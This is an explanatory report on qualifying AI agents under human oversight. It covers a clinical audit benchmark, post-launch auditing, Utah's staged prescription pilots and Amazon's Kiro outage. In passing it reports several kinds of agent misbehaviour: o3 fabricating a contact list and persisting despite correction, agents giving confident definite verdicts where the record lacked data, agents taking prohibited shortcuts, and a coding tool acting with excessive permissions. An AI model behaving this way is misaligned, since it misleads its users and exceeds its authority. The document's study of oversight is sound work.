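Methods based on e-processes allow continuous checking. An e-process works like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or unfavorable if the policy misses its target. To test the 97% target, the invoice company starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.0113 after every correct invoice and by 0.633 after every wrong one. If the true reliability is exactly 97%, the wealth doesn't grow on average, since $0.97 \times 1.0113 + 0.03 \times 0.633 = 1$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check the wealth after every invoice and declare the policy qualified when it reaches 20.

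These multipliers suit a policy with a true reliability of 98.1%, which would need about 1,260 invoices on average. That is between the sizes of the two fixed tests above, which had a 65% chance of success with 1,000 invoices and a 94% chance with 2,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked its own version with 8,000 simulated sequences in which reliability was exactly at the limit. At the worst of the six bet sizes fixed in advance, 4.71% of the sequences wrongly earned a certificate, under the permitted 5%.

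*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses the same idea to find a threshold during operation. It runs a separate test for each candidate threshold, divides the permitted error among these tests, and withholds every answer until one threshold passes. The method requires checking whether each answer was right, including the answers it withheld. This is practical for code with automatic tests, but an invoice company would have to check every invoice by hand until the testing is over.

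Continuous checking still requires stable conditions. A policy that qualified in March may no longer meet its target in June, and detecting this requires monitoring after launch.

### Several stages with one budget

A company might have a small model process each invoice, pass doubtful ones to a larger model, and send whatever remains to a person. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide one error budget among such stages.

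A stage's contribution to the system's error rate is the share of all cases in which it accepts a wrong answer. If the larger model accepts ten of every 100 invoices and gets two wrong, its own error rate is 20%, but it contributes only 2 percentage points to the total. Since at most one stage accepts each invoice, these contributions add up exactly to the system's rate of accepted errors, even if the models tend to make the same mistakes. A 3% limit on accepted errors could therefore be divided into 1% for the small model and 2% for the larger one.

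The procedure uses separate data for constructing candidate policies, choosing one, and certifying each stage. If any stage exceeds its share, the company uses a fallback fixed in advance, such as reviewing everything. The company also learns which stage failed, which a single test of the whole system wouldn't reveal.

The procedure needs more labelled data because every stage requires its own certification set. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues report results for a budget of 45%, which allows the system to accept a wrong answer on almost half of all queries. That is enough to compare methods, but an organisation with a 97% target would need much better models before the procedure could certify anything useful. The guarantee is also an average over the data used to set up the system, and it covers only accepted answers. The organisation therefore has to measure errors in the final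 human stage separately and count them towards the same 3%.

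## A full example with sixteen agents auditing patient records

In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues took 16 agents through the whole procedure, from test cases to a qualified policy. The agents read hospital records and answered questions about patients' care. For each agent, the researchers looked for the least human review that would qualify it at a reliability target of 76%.

### One question with four possible verdicts

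The cases come from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by mostly the same team. They developed 25 audit questions with clinicians and paired each with 30 patients from one medical centre, making 750 cases. The agents could search the patient's record, run calculations and read a fixed set of clinical guidelines, but they couldn't use the web.

One of the questions is the earlier example of acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. A creatinine value after the scan counts as a sign of injury if it is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. For a baseline of 1.0, a value of 1.3 is enough. The agent then gives one of four verdicts:

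- **Yes**, if at least one value in the 48 hours is high enough.
- **No**, if there are at least two values and none is high enough.
- **Indeterminate: lack of data**, for example if there is only one value and it is normal, because the peak may have come later.
- **Indeterminate: medically ambiguous**, for example if the patient is on long-term dialysis, so that the usual thresholds don't apply.

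A correct indeterminate verdict counts as a success. The verdict is separate from the policy's decision to send a finished audit to a clinician, since an agent can be very confident that the record lacks the necessary data.

When the right verdict was indeterminate, all 16 agents still answered yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases. In one such case, a patient with liver disease had become confused, and the agents had to identify the trigger. Scale AI explains that someone should have tested the fluid in the patient's abdomen for infection, but nobody took a sample, so the agents couldn't determine the trigger from the record. Thirteen agents gave a definite answer anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. The three that gave the right verdict stated 0%, 50% and 95%. If a hospital had reviewed every verdict with stated confidence below 90%, it would have caught seven of the 13 wrong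 ones and accepted the other six.

### Where the reference verdicts came from

Three language models judged each case using the full marking criteria, which the tested agents didn't receive, and the majority verdict became the reference. The models all agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided the other 11. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the 16 agents tested. This may have helped GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy on the full benchmark (76.1%).

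Clinicians also checked a sample of 75 cases, 70 of which had a majority verdict. They agreed with the reference in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but in only 18 of the 24 where the models split. If these rates hold for the whole benchmark, a clinician would dispute about 46 of the 750 reference verdicts, or 6%. The clinicians worked from the models' reports instead of the patient records, so they could easily have missed evidence that all three models missed.

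### From saved runs to a frozen policy

Each agent audited each case once and stated its confidence as a percentage, which served as the routing signal. Chatrath and colleagues then randomly split the cases into a development half and a qualification half of 375 each, using the same split for every agent.

With the five-point margin, a policy needed an estimated reliability of at least 81% on the development half. To qualify, it then needed a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 76% on the other half.

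No clinician reviewed the cases that the policies selected. The study assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right verdict. For Claude Sonnet 5, the threshold sent 111 of the 375 cases to review and accepted 264, of which 221 were right. The estimated reliability is therefore

$$\frac{221 + 0.9 \times 111}{375} = 85.6\%$$

The lower bound is 82.6%. It allows for uncertainty about the 264 accepted cases but treats the assumed 90% as exact.

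### Two agents with almost the same accuracy

The table shows results for eight of the 16 agents. Accuracy and AUROC come from the development half, and the other figures come from the qualification half.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
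| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differ in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 needs people to review 39.2% of cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. For 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 needs 96 more reviews, or about a third more.

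The difference arises because Sonnet 5 has a better routing signal, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4. In the half of cases where each agent was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. Both make about the same number of errors overall, so more of Sonnet 5's errors are in the low-confidence cases that go to review.

The study compares review rates, not total costs, but the benchmark paper reports that a run costs 73 cents per case with GPT-5.4 and 92 cents with Sonnet 5. Over 100 cases, GPT-5.4 saves 19 dollars but needs about ten more reviews. Sonnet 5 is therefore cheaper overall if a review costs more than about two dollars, which a clinician's time almost certainly would.

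The two agents' accuracies differ more outside the development half. The published results imply that on the qualification half Sonnet 5 was right in 75.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 69.3%. Over all 750 cases, the figures are 73.9% and 71.1%. This doesn't undermine the explanation, because the thresholds were set on the development half, where the accuracies matched. The sample size is a bigger problem. With 375 cases, the margin of error on the difference in AUROC is about 0.08, as large as the difference itself, so the gap in review rates could be smaller on another set of cases.

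### Why GLM-5.2 failed and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed

GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9%, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target. It didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would have raised the bound only to 73.6%, still below the target, because they saw so few of the cases.

GLM-5.2's high score on the development half seems to have been partly luck. It was right in 75.7% of cases there, level with the best agents, but the published results imply only 71.5% on the qualification half. Because of the high development score, the procedure chose too lenient a threshold. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, and review of 32.0% of cases, to qualify.

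Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent with only five different confidence values, reached 81% on the development half only with a threshold that sent every case to a person. That policy qualifies at exactly 90%, the assumed success rate of the reviewers, but the hospital would pay for an agent and still do all the work itself.

But Gemini 3.1 Pro had done worse on the development half (70.9%) than on the qualification half (about 74.4%). One rejected threshold would have sent 33.6% of cases to review. Chatrath and colleagues had tested it on the qualification half for a lower target, and its lower bound was 80.8%, well above 76%. A hospital should test this threshold on new cases before concluding that the agent is unusable.

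### A better signal that led to more review

Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy on the development half, and Qwen had the better signal. Even so, Qwen needed almost twice as much review at the 76% target. The order of the two agents depends on the target:

| Reliability target | Qwen-3.7-Plus | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 22.7% reviewed | 33.9% reviewed |
| 76% | 61.9% reviewed | 33.9% reviewed |
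| 80% | 61.9% reviewed | 61.1% reviewed |

Many of Qwen's cases share the same stated confidence, so its review rate rises in large jumps. The more lenient thresholds missed the hospital's 76% target on the development half, and the next one gave 87.4% reliability, 11 points above the target.

The hospital could avoid most of this waste by choosing between two thresholds at random. If it applied Qwen's 61.9% policy to a random 35% of cases and the 22.7% policy to the rest, it would review about 36% of cases and reach a reliability of about 81%, based on the qualification results. This is nearly the same as MiniMax-M3. The study allowed only one fixed threshold per agent, so part of the apparent difference between agents comes from this restriction.

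### What the five-point margin does

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the exercise for 31 targets up to 85%, which gave 496 policies for the 16 agents. With the margin, 95% of the policies qualified, compared with 46% without it. This strongly supports using some margin, though the 95% includes policies that send every case to people and therefore pass automatically.

With the margin, most of the agents that qualified at 76% had an estimated reliability well above 80%. *Introducing READY*, the study's announcement by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, reports that a target of about 85% leads to full human review for every agent. This is largely because of the margin. To qualify at 85%, a policy has to reach 90% on the development half. The reviewers were assumed to be 90% accurate, and the agents were less accurate than that at every confidence threshold, so no mixture of agent and reviewer decisions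 could reach 90%.

On the qualification half, much less review was enough. The policy the procedure chose for Sonnet 5 at the 80% target sent 41.6% of cases to people, and its lower bound was 85.6%. It would have passed a test at 85% if someone had chosen it in advance.

### If reviewers are right only 80% of the time

The 90% is an assumption, so Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole selection with other values.

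| Assumed review success | Average share of cases reviewed | Highest target met without full review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | at least 85% |
| 95% | 44.6% | at least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | at least 85% |

Lowering the assumption from 90% to 80% adds an average of 23 percentage points of review across all 31 targets, and 311 of the 496 policies then send every case to a person. At the 76% target, nine of the 16 agents need full review. Sonnet 5 needs review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 68.8%, so the gap between them grows from about 10 percentage points to 27.

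These figures assume the hospital expects reviewers to be right in 80% of cases and sets its thresholds accordingly. A hospital that planned for 90% but got 80% would still be using the thresholds it set for 90%. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify, because it requires reviewers to be right in only 67.7% of cases. GPT-5.4's policy requires 80.5% and would narrowly fail.

A more pessimistic assumption can help an agent qualify. GLM-5.2 fails at every assumed value from 85% to 100% but passes at 80%, because the procedure then sets a stricter threshold and sends 37.6% of cases to review.

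For the cases that a good signal would select, clinician accuracy of 80% seems at least as plausible as the assumed 90%. Clinicians matched the reference verdict in 91% of the 70 cases in the benchmark's check. But policies send doubtful cases to review, and on the 24 cases that had divided the models, clinicians matched the reference only 75% of the time. In another check, two clinicians judged the same 25 cases and agreed on 80% of them. These samples are small, and some of the mismatches may be errors in the reference.

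We can also express the assumption as the share of errors that clinicians fix. Sonnet 5's policy sent 111 cases to review, of which about 61 were already right and 50 were wrong, judging from the published results. To end up with 90% right, clinicians would have to fix about 39 of the 50 errors (78%) without spoiling any correct verdict. In the studies of human reviewers described earlier, people caught between 14% and about 60% of planted errors, but those tasks were different, and a clinician who redid the audit from scratch might do much better. If clinicians fixed 60% of the errors, review success would be about 82%. Sonnet 5's policy would meet its break-even value if they fixed only 28%, so the conclusion that it can reach 76% is fairly robust.

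### Sending every indeterminate verdict to a person

Chatrath and colleagues also tested a rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to review, along with any yes or no below a confidence threshold. They included it as an example of bad practice and expected it to waste reviewers' time, but it needed slightly less review on average (48.9% compared with 53.0%).

The rule works because indeterminate verdicts were often wrong. Across all agents, a "yes" was right 85.6% of the time, a "no" 65.7%, "lack of data" 54.4% and "medically ambiguous" 33.6%. Average stated confidence fell much less, from 89% for a "yes" to 80% for "medically ambiguous", so the type of verdict adds information about accuracy beyond stated confidence.

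At the 76% target, this rule cut the review rate from 29.6% to 21.1% for Sonnet 5, from 39.2% to 31.2% for GPT-5.4, and from 100% to 52.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, GPT-5.6 Luna no longer qualified. Chatrath and colleagues object that the rule depends on indeterminate verdicts remaining unreliable and has no way to detect a change. That is a good reason to monitor the rule but not to exclude it. A hospital could include both kinds of rule among its candidates and use the development cases to choose between them.

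### Counting shortcuts as failures

The main analysis scores only the agent's verdict. A stricter version also requires that the agent took no prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Agents took at least one prohibited shortcut in about 22% of the 12,000 runs.

With the stricter criterion, the average review rate over all targets rises from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 needs a review rate of 41.6% and GPT-5.4 needs 46.9%, so the gap between them shrinks by almost half. According to the paper's text, both become undeployable, but its table shows that both qualify at these rates. The agents that become undeployable are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose review rates rise from about 38% to 100%.

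GPT-5.5 was the judge of these shortcuts and also had the lowest rate of them, at 12.7%. That could be a coincidence, but a hospital using this criterion should have clinicians check some of the judge's decisions.

### What a hospital could conclude

A hospital could use the procedure, but it would need to test the thresholds on its own audits before adopting them. The benchmark weights its 25 questions equally, although the agents' average accuracy ranged from 37% on the hardest question to 92% on the easiest. A hospital that mostly asks hard questions would get lower reliability from the same policy. Chatrath and colleagues describe the mix of verdicts as natural, but according to the benchmark paper, the team deliberately balanced the cases, and the mix doesn't estimate how common each verdict is in practice.

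The 76% target is also low. It allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, while the study assumes that clinicians get 90% right. GPT-5.5 reached about 76% on the full benchmark without any review, so much of the 21.3% review in its policy serves to prove, from 375 cases and with a margin, that it meets the target, rather than to raise reliability to 76%.

The study covers one kind of work, and people review it only after the agent has finished, so it provides no evidence about approval gates or checkpoints. It also doesn't include the time a review takes. Checking an audit may require rereading much of the patient's record, so the hospital could save less labour than the review rates suggest.

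Scale AI, where the lead authors work, has an interest in the method's success. Xue and colleagues present READY as a suite of benchmarks for large organisations, with financial services and other industries to follow. The study still reports results that are awkward for its argument, including those for the rule that was supposed to perform badly. No independent replication or detailed reply seems to have appeared yet. The most useful follow-up would be to have clinicians review the selected cases, which would replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure.

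## Keeping to the target after launch

Even if the invoice company's policy of reviewing the low and middling groups passed a proper test in March, that result applies to the agent, invoices and reviewers as they were then. Any of these can change without a decision by the company.

Replacing the agent's model with a more accurate one can lower reliability under the same oversight policy. Suppose a new version of the agent gets 94% of invoices right, up from 92.7%, but reports high confidence more often. It does so on 900 of 1,000 invoices, 40 of which are wrong, and reviewers get 96% of the other 100 right. The total is 860 + 96 = 956 correct invoices, so reliability falls from 98.1% to 95.6%, below the 97% target. A change to a connected tool can also lower reliability, for example if the supplier lookup starts returning closed accounts.

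The vendor may decide when such changes happen. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning by Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may significantly change a medical AI tool after adoption, and that the changes may receive less scrutiny than the original version did.

A change in the cases the agent receives may affect only the cost at first. If more invoices are hard to read and the agent reports low confidence in them, the policy sends them to people, so the queue grows but reliability may hold. Confident errors are more dangerous because reviewers never see them. If a new invoice layout causes 20 of these errors a day, reliability falls to 96.1%.

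Reviewers change too. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to oversee the agent, in addition to suffering from automation bias and fatigue. The policy can then miss its target even though the agent and the invoices are the same, as it can when reviewers are overloaded. Reid and colleagues suggest having people handle some cases themselves to maintain their skills. This could also give the company a current measure of how accurate people are without the agent.

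### Which changes require new runs

Repeating the whole qualification after every change would be expensive and often unnecessary. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by whether the saved runs still describe the system:

| What changed | Example | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption | The target, the price of a review or the reviewers' success rate | Recalculate from the existing records |
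| The evaluator or success criterion | An invoice must now also have the right cost centre | Score the saved runs again |
| The agent, its tools, its environment or the population of cases | A new model version, or invoices from another country | Run the agent again and repeat the qualification |

Rescoring saved runs works only if they include everything needed to apply the new criterion. If the company saved only the amounts and tax rates, it has to rerun the agent to check whether the agent chooses the right cost centre.

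Recalculation can also require more work than it appears from the table. If the reviewers' success rate falls to 93%, the company can immediately calculate from its existing records that the policy's reliability is 96.9%, which is below the target. It can use the same records to choose a stricter threshold, but it then needs to test the changed policy on new cases because it has already seen the qualification results.

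The company has to know what it tested to know which row of the table applies. Chatrath and colleagues attach each result to exact versions of the agent, environment, evaluator and cases. A correction creates a new record instead of overwriting the old one. These records don't help if a vendor updates the model without announcing it, so the company should use a fixed model version where the vendor offers one. The rule for new runs covers "material" changes, so someone has to decide whether a change such as a reworded prompt is material.

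Reviewer fatigue and new invoice layouts don't appear in any change log, so the company can detect them only by measuring. It can test reviewers with seeded errors and audit a sample of the invoices they never see.

### Auditing the work nobody reviewed

Errors in unreviewed invoices go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Complaints reveal some, but an overpaid supplier has less reason to complain than an underpaid one.

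The company's agent processes 1,000 invoices a day, and 600 of them go through without review. At the tested error rate of 0.5%, about three of those 600 are wrong. If an auditor checked 30 of the 600 at random each day, the checks would cover 600 invoices over 20 working days, and about three of those would contain errors.

If the company sets an alarm at six errors, it will go off by chance in about 8% of 20-day periods, or roughly once a year. If the error rate doubles to 1%, the expected number of errors is six, and the alarm goes off only about 55% of the time. (If the company checks a rolling 20-day total every day, it will get more false alarms than this.)

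A larger or better-targeted sample helps:

| Daily audit | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubling detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 at random | 6 errors | 8% | 55% |
| 60 at random | 10 errors | 8% | 76% |
| 120 at random | 18 errors | 6% | 91% |
| 30 from new suppliers only | 18 errors | 6% | 91% |

The last row assumes that 100 of the 600 invoices come from new suppliers and contain two of the three daily errors. Checking only these is as powerful as a random sample four times the size, as long as the error rate doubles among new suppliers, but it would miss any problem with the other 500 invoices. If the auditor takes 24 invoices from new suppliers and six from the rest, the company still detects a doubling among new suppliers about 86% of the time, with a similar false-alarm rate, and might also notice problems among the others. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the company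 has to weight each group by its share of invoices.

The five reviewers can handle 480 invoices a day within their 80% limit, and the policy already sends them 400. They could add 60 audits at the usual three minutes each, but 120 would require a sixth reviewer.

Whether auditing 30 invoices a day is enough depends on how far the policy exceeds its target. Doubling the error rate among accepted invoices lowers reliability only from 98.1% to 97.8%. Reliability would fall below the 97% target only with more than 14 errors a day among those invoices, a rate of about 2.3%. At that rate, the alarm goes off more than 99% of the time, and the audit finds the sixth error on about the ninth day. The cheaper policy with 217 reviews has no such margin, so even a small increase in errors would make it miss the target. It would need a much larger audit, which would use up some of the money saved on reviews.

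These calculations assume that auditors find every error. If they find only 60%, the alarm at six errors detects a doubling about 16% of the time. Auditors therefore need more time per invoice than ordinary reviewers. For work with many steps, Reid and colleagues suggest giving people a sample of completed workflows and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. The organisation can then measure how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take.

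After an alarm, the company could check several hundred accepted invoices within a few days before changing the policy. This would usually distinguish bad luck from a real decline. The company can also use the audited invoices as labelled cases to test the next version of the agent.

### Dividing a limited number of checks

An organisation with many types of work must also decide how many checks each type gets. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which a company wants the average human answer to each of many questions. An AI model predicts every answer cheaply. People answer only a sample, and the company uses their answers to correct the AI's averages.

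The value of another human answer depends on the variation that remains after accounting for the AI's prediction. Ye and colleagues call this the rectification difficulty, $A_q$, of question $q$. If a question has importance $w_q$ and each human answer costs $c_q$, the best number of answers to collect is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}$$

A question with four times the difficulty therefore gets twice as many answers. The company doesn't know the difficulties in advance, so the method starts with three human answers per question, estimates each difficulty, and adds a bonus where the estimate is still uncertain. The next human answer goes to the question where it should reduce the error most per unit of cost. Every new answer improves both the average and the estimate of difficulty.

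In simulations with 100 questions, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, whose answers GPT-4.1-mini predicted, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The method helps more when the questions vary more in difficulty. In the simulations, the error of an equal split was 36.7% above the best possible when difficulties varied widely, but only 6.4% above it when they were similar.

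The study doesn't cover agents or audits, but its formula can be applied to the invoices. For estimating the overall error rate, a group's importance is the square of its share of invoices. The formula then assigns about 12 of the 30 daily checks to new suppliers, compared with five in a random sample. This split would match the precision of random sampling with about a quarter fewer checks. But 24 checks are better than 12 for detecting a doubling of the error rate among new suppliers, so the company has to decide what the audit is for.

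Learning how difficult each group is would also take longer with invoices. When one invoice in 500 is wrong, the three starting checks almost always find no errors, so the company would need weeks of audits, or its test results, to learn which groups need more checking.

### Widening autonomy in stages

An organisation can begin with full review and then release one type of work from it at a time. During full review, it learns both what the agent would have done and what a person decided, so it can estimate the reliability of many less restrictive policies. But any error the reviewer misses gets counted as a success for the agent.

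Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Since January 2026, an agreement that suspends some of the state's usual rules has allowed an AI service called Doctronic to handle renewals for about 190 medicines. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they are sent. The system then works alone, calling a clinician when its rules require it. A good record with blood pressure drugs therefore doesn't exempt asthma drugs from these reviews.

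The Utah Department of Commerce has published numerical conditions for another company, Legion. Physicians must agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). After that, the company checks random samples every month. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first stage about 13% of the time. The second stage provides most of the evidence, since nine disagreements in 1,000 show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least about 98.4%.

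Doctronic's first results would not have met Legion's conditions. TechTarget reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who found 31% of these referrals overly cautious. The state's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce this caution. That seems sensible at this stage, when an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes and a wrong renewal could harm someone.

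Nonalgorithmic cites more recent figures, reported by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER, for 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 reviewed renewals with safety concerns, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of that group. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events.

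Agreement is also a weaker test than correctness, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered and could agree with one that a blood test would have ruled out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and that the state has started an independent review. The state's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot agreement only after it was signed, asked in April for the pilot to be suspended.

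Conditions for narrowing autonomy matter as much as conditions for widening it. The invoice company might release small invoices from known suppliers without full review once that category has passed its own test, and return them to full review after an audit alarm, a severe error or a new model version. Narrowing should require less evidence than widening, because a few weeks of unnecessary review do much less harm than a few weeks of undetected errors. But the company has to be able to carry it out. Its five reviewers can't check all 1,000 invoices a day, so returning to full review would also mean slowing the agent to 480 a day.

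Without written conditions for stopping an agent, people may wait too long. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and four agents spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The organisers banned o3 only after months of similar fabrications.

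### How Amazon tightened its sign-off

Amazon added a human check after an incident involving Kiro, its AI coding tool. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, reportedly failed for 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. According to GeekWire, Amazon says the failure affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions.

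The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers could make changes without the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Kiro, one of these tools, asks for authorisation by default, but asking the person already running it doesn't involve a second person.

Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. Even if Amazon is right about the cause, peer review is a reasonable response, since a second engineer might notice excessive permissions whether a person or an AI agent is using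 them. Amazon hasn't published figures showing whether incidents became rarer.

Amazon disputes a report that it tightened oversight a second time. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that blocked checkout for millions of customers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes an internal briefing, obtained by the Financial Times, that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. The article also reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such requirement exists, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The peer review that followed the December incident is therefore better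 documented.

### What a clean record says about rare failures

A long period without serious trouble is weak evidence about rare, severe failures, so it is a weak reason to reduce oversight. Suppose the invoice company audits 30 accepted invoices a day for 250 working days and finds no fraudulent payment. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one accepted invoice in 2,500 is fraudulent. Because the agent accepts 150,000 invoices a year without review, there could still be up to about 60 fraudulent payments among them. If the company could be sure of noticing every fraud without an audit, all 150,000 invoices would count as evidence, but the upper limit would still be about three fraudulent payments a year.

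The calculation also assumes that next year will resemble last year. A new model version may fail in new ways, and a fraudster who discovers a weakness will use it repeatedly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also mentions that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they attacked the system. Ordinary patients rarely try to trick the system, so their experience reveals little about those vulnerabilities.

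One reply is to limit what the agent can do, so that safety depends less on its record. Doctronic's system can't issue new prescriptions or renew controlled substances, however a patient words the request. But a limit covers only dangers that someone anticipated, and a permitted action can still do harm. Nonalgorithmic points out that some drugs on the list need blood tests for safe use. It also cites researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine who note that public materials don't show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results. If it can't, it has no way to apply a rule that refers patients with abnormal results to a doctor.

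Making actions reversible reduces the damage from failures nobody anticipated. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the authority to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access to tools and roll back actions that haven't yet taken final effect. The invoice company could hold payments to new accounts for two days. The hold helps only if someone notices the problem within those two days. Some harm can't be reversed at all, such as the harm from a medicine the patient has already taken.

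Staged release limits how often a failure can repeat before anyone notices. Suppose a new version causes a severe error in one accepted invoice in 1,000, and the company needs five days after the first error to discover it. If the new version handled all 600 accepted invoices a day, about three more severe errors would occur in those five days. If it handled only 30 a day, the expected number would be 0.15, but the first error would take about 33 working days to appear on average, instead of less than two. A short trial on a small share of invoices would therefore probably end before the problem appeared.

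The objection is strongest against an organisation that lifts a limit on severe losses because nothing has gone wrong so far. Audits can justify fewer reviews under the reliability target, where errors are common enough to count. To stay within the loss limit, the organisation must rely mainly on restricted permissions and the time it has to reverse an action.
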